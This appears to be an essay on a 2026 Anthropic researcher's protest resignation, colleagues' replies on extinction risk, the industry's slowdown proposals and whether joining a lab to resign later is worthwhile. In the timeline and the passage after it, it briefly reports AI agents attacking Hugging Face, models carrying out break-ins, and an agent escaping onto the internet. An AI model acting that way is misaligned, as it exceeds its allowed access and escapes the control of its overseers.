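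The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for anyone to slow down yet. The labs therefore gave up little by supporting them, and an employee who signed was mostly agreeing with her bosses. A letter asking governments to stop every lab, including the signatories' own employers, would have been a much better test of whether staff will say something their company doesn't want to hear. Even so, almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names. The launch-day list, which akrolsmir (2026) copied to GitHub, has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Some may have feared for their jobs, and others may have disliked publicity.

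The letter still showed politicians that people who build these systems, and who mostly profit from them, thought they might have to slow down. A letter from 1,134 campaigners couldn't have shown that. Senior lab staff had already warned of extinction in a public statement in May 2023, which TIME considered different from earlier letters because so many signatories held powerful positions at AI companies. The 2026 signatories also asked for something a government could fund. But employees didn't need a safety job to sign, so the letter is a weak reason to take one.

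### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, worked on capabilities rather than safety. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it took safety more seriously, and left after four months.

He announced his resignation on X. Most accounts date the post to Tuesday, September 8, including AFP's report in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, dates it to the day before.

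Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* that Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and that he left two months short of that. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still held OpenAI shares, though, which could be worth a great deal if that company goes public. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" and said he was keeping them because he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations.

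Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. In a passage quoted by CTech, he called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure the researchers are under, rather than fake. He told The Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by To Vima, that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He also told Axios that he had never seen Anthropic compromise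 safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would start to "skip steps in the oversight process".

Before he resigned, Coxon took his concerns to his managers and considered moving to a safety job. He decided against it because "even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. This is a moral objection to the job and doesn't imply that the work would have been useless. By November his reason had changed somewhat, and he told AFP that he would ideally like to do safety research but thought there wasn't enough time, and that only political action would slow the companies down.

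Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's post frightened the public without telling anyone what to do. Coxon was vague at first. In October he told the New York City Council that "some kind of slowdown" at the frontier might be necessary, according to news.at's *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026). In November he joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who wanted a ban on models that can build their own successors.

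### Two colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and that it was not clearly on track to have one. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he later explained that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

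Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team there, also agreed, and said he was speaking for himself. He wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align them. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that more senior employees are generally more worried. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

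The writer Cal Newport thought former lab employees had made claims like Coxon's before, and he found the replies from current staff more shocking (Newport). The replies were also more useful as evidence. Anyone could have dismissed Coxon as a disillusioned newcomer who had never worked on alignment, but Hubinger, who runs the research that is supposed to solve alignment, also said it wasn't solved.

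His post fits both sides' accounts of what a worried employee does for a lab. He warned the public in terms no communications department would have chosen. He also vouched for Anthropic's good faith, and by staying he shows other researchers that someone can believe all this and still think the job worth doing. A politician could conclude from the post either that the government must step in or that honest people are in charge.

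Axios reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to attract rules that would suit large incumbents. That motive does not easily explain why someone would give up his Anthropic shares, and it explains even less well why an alignment lead would admit, shortly before a stock market listing, that his company has no plan. But the probability is only Hubinger's opinion. Other serious researchers give a far lower one, and no test inside a lab could establish that the chance of extinction is 10% rather than 1%.

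### What followed, and what might have caused it

More than 100 million people had seen Coxon's post within days. Politicians responded within about 48 hours (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI regulation, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

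Four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk also backed Amodei.

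It is tempting to credit Coxon with all of this, but much of it had begun before he resigned.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic calls for an option to slow or pause frontier development |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its own models |
| July 28 | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier", with Amodei among the signatories |
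| August | Both companies pause some training or testing |
| September 6 | OpenAI's Pachocki supports voluntary steps to slow down, and binding rules |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger and Marks agree with him soon afterwards |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his proposals |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| October | Anthropic agrees to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's |
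| November 30 | Amodei announces a delay to pretraining |

Three months before Coxon quit, Amodei already supported an option to slow down. The resignation may have affected when he published and how many people paid attention. It may also have made the commitment on evaluators harder to put off, since his own head of alignment science had just said publicly that the company lacked a plan. No public evidence settles whether it had either effect. OpenAI's pause later that month had a more obvious cause, the recent escape of one of its agents onto the internet.

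The political response also had other causes. Lichtenberg points out that Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, largely for reasons unrelated to extinction. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building them rapidly, and 77% feared higher electricity bills. A senator who criticised AI companies could now please voters who had never heard of alignment. The US midterm elections in November favoured candidates who backed AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), but this result doesn't establish that Coxon changed anyone's vote.

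His influence is clearest in New York. City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify on October 5 while the council considered AI safety bills, and executives from the leading labs testified under oath at the same hearing. She is unlikely to have invited an unknown pretraining researcher. But a city has limited powers over a frontier lab, and testifying for a bill doesn't ensure that it passes.

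### Earlier departures

The resignations that most affected the industry were probably those of the people who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, which added another competitor to the race. People who think Anthropic made the field safer will consider this the most successful protest so far, while those who think it mainly intensified competition will consider it the most harmful. Coxon joined Anthropic for its seriousness about safety, but concluded that it was racing too.

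Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is the best example of a resignation that changed something specific. His refusal to sign the non-disparagement agreement helped expose its terms, which OpenAI could easily drop and did. Coxon revealed no comparable secret, and he wants the race itself fixed.

That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter. They wrote that without effective government oversight, staff were "among the few people" who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking, as The Hill reported. They asked the labs not to retaliate against people who raise concerns about risk, and to support an anonymous way to alert the public and regulators. California's SB 53 later granted part of this, so the letter plausibly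 had some influence, but the law requires an anonymous channel only inside the company.

A warning's reach seems to depend little on how much its author knows about safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026, as NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reported, and his resignation letter reached about one million people. Coxon, a much less senior researcher from outside the safety teams, reached at least 100 times as many seven months later.

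Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to the public's mood and partly to an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. Because a cascade can spread false warnings as well as true ones, the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him over Sharma or Hinton. The next person to resign can't expect to reach as many people.

### Joining in order to be believed

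People listened to Coxon partly because he had worked at both companies. Insiders may have seen unreleased models, and may be giving up money to speak. They also know what their colleagues say in private, which outsiders can guess but can't testify to. Coxon mostly reported this kind of talk. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

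This fear was already public. AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. In September 2026, the public mainly learned that people at the most safety-minded lab believed their own work carried risks of that size and would say so under their own names.

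Someone might join a lab so that people will believe her when she leaves. In the invented example, an ordinary employee adds 0.0002 points of risk by speeding up the lab. If her resignation made the law that cuts risk by half a point 1 percentage point more likely to pass, it would remove 0.005 points, or 25 times as much, so the plan would break even if one in 25 such people managed it. But pretraining researchers probably speed up a lab more than the average employee does, and a person who spent those years campaigning might have helped the law as much without building anything.

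The odds that a resignation will help are also likely to get worse. The public learns less from each new resignation than from the last, unless the person resigning has seen something new. Joe Rogero warns that a newcomer may not get to see anything new. Someone who plans to resign in protest can also easily put it off while waiting for shares to vest.

The case for speaking out is much stronger for somebody who already works at a lab. She has already incurred most of the downsides of joining, and Hubinger and Marks showed that staff at Anthropic can say alarming things in public without resigning. But they are senior and hard to replace, and their chief executive was about to say something similar. A junior researcher at a company that prefers silence would take a bigger risk, and could also damage her colleagues' influence if managers came to see safety staff as troublemakers. She may do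 more good by first making the same argument on internal company channels, where the people who decide on training runs will read it.

The agreement between Anthropic and METR may weaken the argument for joining as a future witness. If METR's evaluators can see most of what an employee sees, somebody who wants to be a credible witness could work for METR instead, without owning Anthropic shares or helping to build the models. How well this substitutes for working at Anthropic depends on what the agreement allows METR to publish. The agreement also excludes information about model architectures, so a warning like the one OpenAI's three dismissed researchers tried to raise would still have to come from an employee.
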